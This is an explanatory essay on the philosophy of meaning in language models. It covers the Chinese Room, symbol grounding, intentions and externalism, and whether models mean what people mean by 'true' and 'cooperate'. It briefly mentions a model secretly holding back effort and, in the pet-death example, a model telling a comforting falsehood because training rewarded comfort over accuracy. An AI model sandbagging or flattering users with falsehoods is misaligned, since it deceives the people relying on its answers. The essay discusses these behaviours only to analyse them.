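# Whether AI systems understand words as people do, and mean the same by "true" and "cooperate"

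## Understanding a word and meaning the same by it

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to follow instructions and complete tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People give them instructions in ordinary words and get ordinary words back, so it matters whether people and models mean the same things by those words. Philosophers were arguing about machines and meaning decades before these systems appeared, but the machines are now fluent, and researchers can inspect what goes on inside them.

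In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Askell and Carlsmith describe the character that the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. They want the model to lean strongly toward "cooperation with its principal hierarchy", meaning Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and users. They also want it to be truthful, in the sense that it "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". In one of their examples, Claude is partway through a job for a business when it finds evidence that the business is defrauding thousands of people. They say the model should normally raise concerns or decline to continue, and elsewhere they rule out secretly holding back effort. A new employee would know much of what "cooperate" means here without being told, from a lifetime of hearing and using the word.

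The definition of "truthful" uses the words "sincerely", "believes" and "true". Askell and Carlsmith add that a sincere assertion is a genuine first-person assertion that a claim is true, which leaves "true" undefined. They mostly don't define ethical words. They intend such a word to mean whatever it normally means in that context, and they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because so much of its training involves human text. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI similarly argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can act well where their instructions don't say what to do. Both companies' approaches depend on the model being able to grasp a word's normal meaning.

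### How a language model works

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, applies a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. Training changes the weights.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and at this point "cold" gets the same vector whether the sentence is about the weather or an illness. The network then revises the vectors layer by layer to fit the context. Attention, the operation that does most of this revision, computes for each token a weighted combination of information from other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), "The student chose the class because it was easy",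 attention lets the network connect "it" with the class rather than the student. The vectors computed at a given layer are called activations, and most of what researchers know about the insides of these systems comes from studying them.

At the end the network assigns a probability to every token on its list, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the program should assign most of the probability to "be". To write a reply, it picks a likely token, adds that token to the text and repeats the whole computation.

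In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text and code, often trillions of words. At each position it predicts the next token, and the program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The procedure scores the network only on predicting which token comes next, and no part of it specifically involves skin, cities or honesty.

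The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with good responses. People also rank alternative responses, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The most advanced models are then trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. On tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can score their work by whether the result is right.

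We cannot tell from a language model's training objective alone whether the model understands anything. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot understand because pretraining teaches it only to predict tokens. This inference ignores later training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Predicting the last line of a proof is still predicting text, but a model may be unable to do it well without something that works like following the proof. Finding out whether a given network does anything of the kind requires examining the network itself.

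### Two questions, and two kinds of meaning

People who ask whether a machine understands "cooperate" often treat two questions as one: whether it understands anything by the word, and whether it means what we mean. Football fans in Leeds and Dallas both understand the word "football", but they use it for different games. A printed encyclopedia understands nothing, but its sentence about Paris means the same as it would if a reader said it aloud.

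According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing specialists who answered a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Models at the time were much weaker than today's. Someone who agreed could still think that a model doesn't mean quite the same thing by "true" as people do.

Asking for definitions will not settle whether an AI system understands a word or means the same by it as people do. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking university students what "red" means. One says that it is a color, which only names its category. Others mention wavelengths or the rods and cones of the eye, yet small children can pick out red things without knowing about any of that. The students know what "red" means even though they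 can't define it. A language model can produce an excellent definition on request, but that definition is just more text and doesn't show that the model knows what the word means.

The question of whether AI systems understand words draws on an older notion, intentionality, which is the property of being about something. (It has no special connection with intending to do things.) A thought about rain and the sentence "it is raining" on a postcard are both about rain. But the sentence is about rain only because people write and read English, whereas the thought needs no onlooker to interpret it. Philosophers say that the thought has original intentionality and the sentence has derived, or borrowed, intentionality.

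Most people would say that a language model's output, like the postcard, has borrowed meaning. That may be right, but the meaning could be borrowed from more than one source. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) observes that a reader may take marks to be meaningful because she presumes that they come from human practice and intentions. On that account, the meaning comes from the reader. The paper also points out that a book, once written, presents the same words to everybody, and that "Paris" does not turn up at random in human writing, because people use the word while visiting, mapping, governing and arguing about the city. A model learns from that writing and composes new sentences under its influence, so the meaning might instead come from the people who wrote the training text.

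Where the meaning of a language model's output comes from matters when no human reads it. Two software agents, each running on a language model, might negotiate a delivery date overnight with no one reading their messages. If meaning comes only from readers, the messages mean nothing until someone opens the log. If it is inherited from human writers, the messages were about the delivery from the start. In Millière and Buckner's summary, the philosopher Emma Borg takes roughly this second view, that the outputs carry the content their words have in the language community, even though the system has no original intentionality.

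### Three speakers and a rash

Two people can "have different concepts" in several ways, and only some of them interfere with understanding. Suppose a patient types "I have a rash" to a medical chatbot, and a doctor reads the conversation later.

The chatbot's concept and the patient's might differ in reference, which is the thing, kind or property in the world that a word or concept picks out. When the patient and the doctor say "rash", they both refer to a kind of outbreak on the skin. If the chatbot's "rash" refers only to other words, or to something else, then it and the patient are not talking about the same thing, however smooth the conversation. Some philosophers argue that a chatbot can refer to rashes because it got the word from people who already do.

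Two concepts can also refer to the same thing but differ in cognitive significance. They have the same cognitive significance when it is obvious to the thinker that they refer to the same thing. Suppose a patient who knows she has a rash reads "exanthem", a medical term for a widespread rash, in her doctor's letter and worries that she has a second complaint. The philosopher Brian Loar described a case in which this kind of difference causes a misunderstanding between two people. They are watching a television interview with a man they also see every morning on the train, but they haven't noticed that he is the same man. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen, and the other takes this as a remark about the man on the train. The listener has misunderstood the speaker even though both are thinking of the same person.

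A conception is the body of beliefs, examples and associations that someone attaches to a concept. The patient's conception of a rash includes the itch and perhaps last summer's walk through long grass. The doctor's includes shingles, drug reactions and hundreds of other patients. The chatbot's may include most of what dermatology textbooks contain, but no experience of itching. Conceptions change all the time, and people can understand each other despite large differences between theirs. For example, somebody who knows three facts about Leibniz can follow a remark by a scholar who has read all of his letters. The difference is unusual in the chatbot's case because it has the theory without the experience, whereas a person with a partial grasp of rashes has usually had one and lacks the theory.

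So even a very large gap between two speakers' conceptions does not by itself show that they mean different things by a word. Many claims that machines have "different concepts" from ours rest on such gaps.

### Meaning, belief, motive or skill

We can observe directly that two speakers apply a word differently, but we have to infer why. They may mean different things by it, hold different beliefs about the case, have different aims in speaking, or share the word's meaning but differ in how well they can apply it. Different evidence bears on each explanation.

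A botanist says that a tomato is a fruit, and a cook says that it is not. Suppose the cook then learns that a tomato has seeds and grows from the ovary of a flower. If he changes his mind, he had a false belief, and they both meant the same thing by "fruit" from the start. If he already knew those facts and still says that a tomato is not a fruit, they can each restate their claim without using the word. The botanist says that a tomato is the seed-bearing part of a flowering plant, and the cook says that it is not one of the sweet things people eat for dessert. If they agree with both statements and have nothing left to dispute, they meant different things by "fruit".

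The cook might instead say that botanists decide what counts as a fruit, so he must have been wrong. This is called deference: he lets experts fix what his word means, even though he only partly understands it himself. In that case, both sides of the dispute meant the same thing by "fruit". How speakers respond to correction is therefore often better evidence of what they mean than the original mistake.

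A motive for using a word a certain way shows up when the stakes change. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), an importer asked the US Supreme Court for a refund of the duty he had paid on tomatoes, since the law taxed vegetables but not fruit. The Court went by everyday speech and ruled against him. An importer has reason to call a tomato a fruit in court, whatever he calls it at dinner, so the way to learn what he means by the word is to listen to him when no money is at stake. A mistake caused by lack of skill can instead be fixed with more time. Someone who accepts the botanist's rule but has five seconds per vegetable will misclassify the cucumber, and will correct the mistake when given a minute.

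The same questions apply to a language model. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a user whose pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time, and who asks whether they could have done anything differently. Askell and Carlsmith do not want Claude to offer a comforting falsehood. If a model does tell the owner that no treatment would have helped, it might lack the veterinary facts. One can check by asking the same medical question without mentioning a grieving owner. If the model now describes the treatment, it had the facts, and one can ask it whether the comforting sentence was true. An answer of "no" suggests that the model uses "true" in the ordinary sense and that training has rewarded comfort over accuracy, which is the nearest thing here to a motive. If the model insists across many cases that such sentences are true because they are kind, a difference in meaning starts to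 look likely. If its answers flip with slight changes in wording, the problem is probably a lack of skill.

Judging a machine's skill takes particular care because, as Millière and Buckner stress, performance on a task is only fallible evidence of competence. A model may pass a test because the answers, or something close to them, were in its training text. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Models that could solve advanced mathematics problems have wrongly answered variations on the trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. It would be strange to infer from these mistakes that the models meant something different by "heavier" than people do.

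A deeper difficulty, which Donald Davidson made famous for human speakers, is that working out what people believe from what they say requires knowing what their words mean, which in turn requires assuming something about what they believe. A single odd answer can therefore always be explained by either an unusual belief or an unusual meaning. Only a long run of answers narrows the options, and a model's answer to each follow-up question also needs interpreting. Activations help because they provide evidence other than the model's own words.

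### The main positions

The question of what would make a machine's words mean anything belongs to metasemantics, which studies what gives a word its meaning rather than what that meaning is. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the literature into five standard positions, which reduce to four basic ideas about where meaning could come from.

- The words have no meaning for the machine at all. A network that learns only which forms follow which has learned form, and form does not add up to meaning. Søgaard places John Searle here, along with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.
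- They have meaning by role only. A word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and associations that link it to other words, and text is full of evidence about those. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend a view of this kind. They note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are perfectly meaningful and have no clear object in the world to point to.
- They have meaning by structural similarity to the world. If the vectors for color words stand to one another roughly as the colors themselves do, the match can tie the words to the colors, though nobody ever showed the network a color.
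- They have meaning by membership of a language community. Hardly anyone who talks about the Andromeda galaxy has had any contact with it. The word reaches it through a history of use, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model can inherit that connection. A stricter version, the fifth on Søgaard's list, grants reference only to chatbots that have had human feedback.

Søgaard suspects that the first two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hardly anyone denies that these models correctly infer "vehicle" from "car", and the dispute is over whether to call that meaning.

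The four ideas differ on whether a machine means the same as we do. If words have no meaning for the machine, the question does not arise, except about whatever meaning people give them. If a word's meaning is its role in inference, sameness comes in degrees, because no two speakers draw exactly the same inferences from a word. On this view, a model that links "cooperate" to slightly different consequences means something slightly different by it. If meaning depends on structural similarity, sameness can be measured. On the community view, the machine means what we mean by default, even when its conception is bizarre, and anyone who claims otherwise has to defend that claim.

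Søgaard's own proposal is that meaning depends on both internal structure and links to a community. He suggests that the meaning of a color word depends more naturally on structure, and that of a proper name on the chain of people who have used it. It is much less obvious which of the two would fix the meaning of "cooperate".

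## Arguments that machine-produced words have no meaning of their own

Søgaard's proposal assumes that a machine's words have meaning. Several philosophers and linguists deny this. They accept that people can understand a chatbot's sentences but hold that the machine means nothing by them. They differ over what the machine lacks, and some of their arguments apply better to the machines of 1980 or 2020 than to today's.

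### The Chinese Room

The best-known of these arguments is a thought experiment about a man in a room. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) presents it in response to claims about a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI thought such a program literally understood the story.

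Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. An English rulebook tells him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, and he can identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and his replies answers. The rules are so good that his answers look just like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand the story. A computer running the Yale program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand stories either. He thinks the same is true of any other program.

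Searle later set the argument out in steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1990 version, which runs roughly like this:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic: they work on symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore, programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

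Searle's Chinese room supports the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics, because the man inside follows all the rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without knowing what they mean. Searle concludes only that running a program is not enough for understanding. He believes that the brain is a machine that thinks, and that another machine could think if it had the same causal powers.

Defenders of the "systems reply" accept that the man understands no Chinese, but say that the whole system, which includes the man, the rulebook and the scratch paper, does. On this view, the man's ignorance does not show that the system fails to understand, so the thought experiment does not support the claim that syntax is not enough. Searle answers by having the man memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The man now contains the entire system, but he still knows only that "squoggle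 squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". Searle infers that nothing in him understands Chinese, because the system is just a part of him.

But a part of a person can do things that the person can't. Your visual system works out distances from small differences between the images in your two eyes, even if you know no geometry. Searle needs a reason to think that understanding is different. He mostly relies on how implausible it sounds that a man and some bits of paper could understand Chinese together. It does sound implausible, but a rulebook that could handle any question about any story would be unimaginably large, and our intuitions about such an object are not very reliable.

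According to the "robot reply", the symbols mean nothing to the man because nothing connects them to hamburgers. If the computer controlled a robot that could see and move around, its symbols would be about the things it dealt with. People who say this can accept every step of Searle's argument that a program isn't enough, because they think a computer can have more than a program. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle answers that they have conceded his point and that the addition doesn't help anyway. If the room were inside the robot, with some of the Chinese symbols coming from its camera and some of those the man hands out moving its legs, he would still see only shapes. But the reply is about the robot, not the man inside it, so this second answer works only if Searle's answer to the systems reply does.

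The "brain simulator reply" imagines a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story. Its defenders say that if the program doesn't understand the story, neither does she. They reject the claim that syntax is not enough, because the program copies only the formal structure of her brain activity. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves on a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. A Chinese answer comes out, and Searle finds it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand it. Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in 1990 that one worker in a vast parallel system should not expect to understand what the whole system is doing. Searle replied that a gymnasium full of such workers would understand nothing either. He again relies on intuition, which is awkward here because Chinese speakers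 understand Chinese even though no single neuron does.

### Whether language models escape the room

The journalist Robert Wright argues, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, that language models refute Searle's Chinese Room argument. The rulebook in Searle's thought experiment only converts symbols into other symbols, whereas a language model learns to place words in a space with thousands of dimensions. Wright illustrates this with a simplified space that has two dimensions, lethality and speed, where a tiger might be at (10,10), a rattlesnake at (8,3) and a scorpion at (5,2). The model uses this map of words to produce answers, and Wright concludes that it has semantics as well as syntax. He replies to the objection that the map relates words only to other words by saying that some models now also take in images, and can name an apple that someone puts in front of the camera.

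This does not refute the thought experiment. The man in the room could do all of a network's multiplying and adding with a pencil, although a short reply from a large model might take him millions of years. The tiger's coordinates would be somewhere in his notes, but he would have no way of knowing that one of them stood for speed. In the simplified map, Wright labeled the axes himself. Images would reach the man as more numbers, a case Searle already described in his answer to the robot reply.

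Wright's point makes the systems reply much stronger. In Searle's story, it is hard to see what in the room could be about hamburgers, but a language model may have an internal quantity that varies with an animal's speed and affects what the model writes about the animal. Asking the man in the room can't tell us whether this amounts to meaning, since he doesn't know what his numbers correspond to. Wright also proposes defining understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people experience understanding. On that definition, deciding whether a network understands would require comparing it with brains, which a thought experiment can't do.

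The Chinese Room argument shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, and that fluent answers don't prove understanding. It leaves open whether anything else in the room understands.

### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's complaint into a problem that engineers might solve. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how symbols could have a meaning that belongs to the system itself and doesn't depend on the meanings in our heads. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher them, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, by drawing on knowledge of the world and what people tend to say about it. Someone with no first language would have nothing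 to start from. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols directly to things the system can perceive, and building the others out of those.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands chat through an underwater telegraph cable, and a hyperintelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree or a coconut, but it becomes so good at predicting one islander's replies that it can take his place without the other noticing. The other islander then invents a catapult, describes it and asks for advice. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail here, because it knows only which words go with which. They conclude that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, where "meaning" is the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate.

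Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are not sure what the octopus can represent, but they think it has more to work with than this argument suggests. Scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see by studying the patterns those things produce, and a clever octopus could do the same about life on land. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks only on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how likely each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. The octopus also has only small talk to learn from, whereas a language model's training text includes engineering manuals. Language models now write and debug complex software to new specifications, so learning mainly from text does not prevent a system from giving useful help with something new.

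Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still say that the octopus, however helpful, refers to nothing by "catapult". On many theories, a word refers to a thing because of a causal connection with it. The octopus has such a connection to catapults, because catapults cause talk about catapults, which causes changes in the octopus. The connection is indirect, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a barometer can represent a coming storm that neither causes its reading nor results from it. The dictionary and octopus examples show that relations among words don't settle what ties a whole network of words to one set of things rather than another, but they don't show that text contains no evidence about it.

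### Images, tools and actions

Many current systems are not in the octopus's position. In the models Goldstein and Levinstein describe, images and words share one space of vectors, so the model can relate a picture of a cat to the word "cat". Google's PaLM-E connects a language model to a robotic arm, and the system can find a bag of potato chips on a counter and pick it up. Other agents use web browsers and code editors. They write out a plan, run tests and change the plan when a test fails.

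Giving a model input from a camera would not persuade Searle, who argued that a camera only supplies more symbols. It does provide much of what Harnad asked for, at least for words like "cat", because the model can apply the word to things it perceives. Bender and Koller's claim does not cover such models, because it was about learning from form alone.

Pictures add little for words like "true" and "cooperate", since no picture shows what truth looks like. Acting may add more. An agent that writes "the tests pass" and then runs them gets a result that doesn't depend on how people write about tests. If two agents agree on who will edit which file and one overwrites the other's work, the other has to deal with an actual failure to cooperate, and both can then use "cooperate" for something that has affected their own tasks.

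### What speakers intend

A parrot in a kitchen sees plenty of crackers, but many people would doubt that it means anything by "cracker". One reason is that it may not be trying to tell anybody anything. In 1957, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that what a speaker means depends on what she is trying to do to her audience. Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, sets out the definition, which amounts to the following. A speaker S means something by uttering x if S intends:

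1. that an audience A form a certain belief or respond in a certain way;
2. that A recognize that S intends this; and
3. that A's recognition of the intention be part of the reason why A forms the belief or responds.

Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a theater means something by it if she wants people to leave and expects them to realize that this is why she is shouting. Someone who shouts the same word because of a nervous tic means nothing by it, even if the audience reacts the same way.

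Requiring the intentions that Grice described is too demanding as a test for meaningful language in general. Leighton mentions a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want". She probably has no intentions about whether her parents recognize her intentions. People who ask "How's it going?" are usually not trying to produce a belief. If somebody absentmindedly scribbles "It's raining", a passerby can still learn about the weather from it. So chatbots' words may still have meaning even if chatbots lack these intentions.

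### Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, require much less of a speaker than Grice did. Their argument has two premises:

- A language model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
- Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kinds.

One argument that meaning requires intentions is based on cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks she is talking about that. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false. If they are right, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners understood it differently. Likewise, if Sita calls a boy "quite tall", whether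 she means tall for a five-year-old depends on her.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to every word. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which one a speaker is using. They think the speaker's intentions and her beliefs about what words mean do this, and that these can be implicit. Sita doesn't have to think about linguistic conventions. She has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention to use "bat" for the animal is just the fact that her concept of the animal explains why she says the word.

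The cases of ambiguity are convincing, but they don't establish the general claim. Even if nothing settles which kind of bat a sentence is about, the sentence still has only a couple of possible readings in English, so it is far from meaningless. The general claim therefore depends on the idea that only a speaker's attitudes can connect her words to English. People who think a history of use can connect them will reject that idea.

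Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for claiming that models lack the right intentions. Tokens often don't line up with units of meaning. Engineers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its input as language. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. And because the program picks tokens partly at random, it may give conflicting answers to the same question. A person telling someone how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU, by contrast, only chooses among different ways of saying what she believes.

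They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment, and so cannot tell the two apart. This is true only before attention has revised the vector. The activations for "bat" after a paragraph about caves differ from those after a paragraph about cricket, and they can lead to different continuations. An internal state that goes with one reading and explains the output is close to their description of an implicit intention. They could reply that the state still has no connection with actual bats, but that repeats the grounding problem and adds no separate argument about intentions. Their point about proteins concerns a kind of network before training, so it has little bearing on one that has learned from trillions of words. Inferring that a model "intends only to predict tokens" because it was "trained to predict tokens" looks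 like the redescription fallacy.

Some philosophers reply that deference is enough for a speaker to borrow a word's meaning from her community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing also requires an intention. They quote Saul Kripke's observation that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it for the emperor. To borrow the name, he must intend to use it as the person he got it from did. The example shows that a new intention can break the link to earlier uses. It is less clear that an intention is needed to keep the link when nobody is trying to break it.

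Others reply that words get their meaning from their role in inference. The easiest case is "and". If you are willing to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B", you seem to mean *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high voltage in place of truth. They say the pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B can be true or false, and they have already argued that a model's sentences can't be. Their answer works against someone who considers "and" by itself. But a defender of the inferential view would say that all the words in A and B get their meanings from their roles at the same time, and a simple circuit has nothing comparable.

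People learn a lot from chatbots' outputs, which may seem odd if the outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare reading them to finding an English sentence in a trail that an ant has left in the sand. In their view, we pretend that a competent speaker produced the sentence, and with a chatbot we do well to choose the reading most likely to teach us something. They call this attributed meaning "ersatz meaning". They have shown that if words need a producer with intentions, and language models have none, then the outputs mean only what readers make of them, but they have not shown that language models lack intentions.

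### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Goldstein and Levinstein first ask whether a model's internal states represent anything. They take five conditions from different theories of representation. The states should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behavior, combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, as biological functions do. They argue that language models meet all five, drawing mostly on research into what happens inside networks. For selection, they point to training, which tends to keep the weights that reduce prediction errors. They admit that a Roomba may meet some of the conditions to a small degree.

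A system could represent the world without wanting or intending anything. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behavior. Agents that write software provide some evidence that AI systems have both, since it is natural to explain what they do by what they are trying to build and what they believe about the code. But users set the agents' goals, each session typically starts without any memory of earlier ones, and small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. One reply is that every conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

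Some of these obstacles matter less than others. Employees get most of their goals at work from other people, and a man with severe amnesia can still intend to make lunch. Instability is more serious, because if slightly rewording a prompt reverses what a model seems to want, saying that it wants something is of little use for predicting what it will do. But the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are much simpler than a stable set of goals. A model could have them within a single reply even if it were inconsistent from one day to the next.

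### Referring to something new

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, look for signs of intention in what models can refer to. They first develop the view that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on meaning without having beliefs or intentions. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original does. New sentences can inherit meaning too. A program that takes a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and swaps in another name might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the sentence's structure and the name's connection to Plato. A program that picked every word at random might produce the same string by luck, but the string would have no more meaning than sand that the wind had blown into the shape of a sentence. Lederman and Mahowald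 argue that language models are more like the program that swaps names, because they reliably turn intelligible training text into intelligible output.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model is not sensitive to intelligibility, because training would have produced exactly the same model if people had used the same strings with very different meanings. But a photocopier would also have produced the same pages if the words on them had meant something else, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are usually meaningful.

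New names are harder to explain on the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. The task required a name nobody had used for him before, so its reference can't come from the training text. In another example, which they argue is within models' abilities, a model makes a picture out of typed characters, then names its parts and uses those names to describe it, so the names refer to something that did not exist until the model made it.

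They also consider whether the name could get its reference from some person's intentions. They consider the people who gave feedback in training, but expect that models without such feedback could do the task as well. The reference could come from the developers' intentions, but a team might build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. It could come from the user's, but a random process might have generated the prompt. If the reader's interpretation were enough, a frog that croaked only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounded like "rain", would be speaking English. But if the model itself has intentions, it can introduce a name as people do.

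Lederman and Mahowald regard this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The Starlight example is weaker evidence than it looks. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with Robespierre, so those facts fit both men. One could rerun the conversation many times from just after the model's description, asking each time who Starlight is. If the answer were sometimes Robespierre and sometimes Saint-Just, it would be doubtful that the model had been referring to either. Even if it always named Robespierre, a description made of familiar words might fix the reference without any intention. The typed picture is a better example, but "the circle at the top left" is also made of familiar words. New names therefore show that the library view needs an account of how descriptions can introduce names, but not that the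 view must be false.

### Tracking norms and being answerable to them

Leighton thinks that language models take part in our linguistic practices but are not responsible to the norms of those practices. Models are sensitive to norms, meaning that they adjust what they write to the rules of language and to correction. A responsible speaker also recognizes that the norms bind her, and treats what she says as a commitment that others can hold her to. In Leighton's example, a user asks what Paris is known for and the model lists the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologizes and describes that town's replica tower with a cowboy hat. The model has responded to a norm, but it may apologize for a mistake and then repeat it in a new conversation. It may also argue that an action is right and then, when someone frames the question differently,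 that it is wrong, without trying to reconcile the two. Leighton thinks stored memories don't solve this, because a system can retrieve an old statement without standing by it.

These examples concern how current systems work, but Leighton also calls the gap conceptual and says better training won't close it. That is hard to accept without more argument, because an agent that kept a record of its claims, checked new ones against them and retracted those it couldn't defend would at least be closer to standing by what it said.

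The distinction matters for words that people use to commit themselves. A person who says "It's true, I checked" can expect blame if it is false, and "I'll cooperate" is close to a promise. A model might apply "true" and "cooperate" correctly to other people's statements and actions and still be unable to commit itself by using them. Leighton's examples are good evidence that this is true of the models described, but not that the models' words are meaningless, which Leighton doesn't believe.

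### Consciousness and meaning

Some people who doubt that machines mean anything are doubting that machines are conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Searle identified original intentionality, which he called intrinsic, with conscious intentionality. But Wright points out that Searle's 1980 paper doesn't mention consciousness. Wright also notes that someone may monitor a sound without being aware of it, and that some philosophers would say her unconscious state is about the sound. Interpretationists don't require consciousness for belief or intention either. The Chinese Room doesn't show that consciousness is necessary for meaning, though it may turn out to be.

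Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that being conscious would not be enough for a chatbot to mean something by its words. In his example, someone copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they stand for. She is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but they mean nothing to her, even if an Egyptologist can read them. A conscious chatbot might be in the same position with English. Krzanowski thinks it would also need beliefs that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. His example shows that consciously producing a sign is not enough to mean something by it. It doesn't show that a conscious being could fail to mean anything at all, since the copier has meaningful thoughts, for instance about the shapes she is drawing. So even if a chatbot were conscious, we would still have to ask what, if anything,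 it meant by "true".

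## Reference through a language community and a training history

Cappelen and Dever (2021) are externalists, which means they hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they treat it as a mistake to look for the meaning of a machine's words only inside the machine. It would be a similar mistake to look for a banknote's value in its paper and ink, since that value depends on what people do with it. If externalism is right, a machine could lack much of what Searle looked for inside it and still refer to things.

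### Names, trees and a sore thigh

Saul Kripke worked out the view for proper names. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone who has picked up the name "Feynman" can refer to Richard Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman was a famous physicist, which is also true of Einstein. On Kripke's account, he can do this because a chain of speakers connects his use of the name to the occasion when Feynman was named.

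Hilary Putnam made a similar point about kinds of things. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still referred to elms, because other people could tell the trees apart and he was using their word. He also imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet, because those were the liquids people had been drinking and talking about.

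Tyler Burge described a patient who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh, so it seems that he had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. There his belief would have been true and about a different condition. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word, so what the man believes depends partly on their usage. Philosophers call this view social externalism. The patient defers to doctors about "arthritis" as the cook might defer to botanists about "fruit".

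### Whether a model stands in the chain

People wrote "Feynman" in a model's training text because other people had used the name for Feynman. Mandelkern and Linzen think this history may be enough for the model's use of the name to refer to him. In one of their examples, Luke reads an article whose only sentence is "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved it, so the one thing Luke has read about Peano is false. Luke is still talking about Peano when he repeats the sentence, and a language model's training text usually contains far more about a person than Luke's article does.

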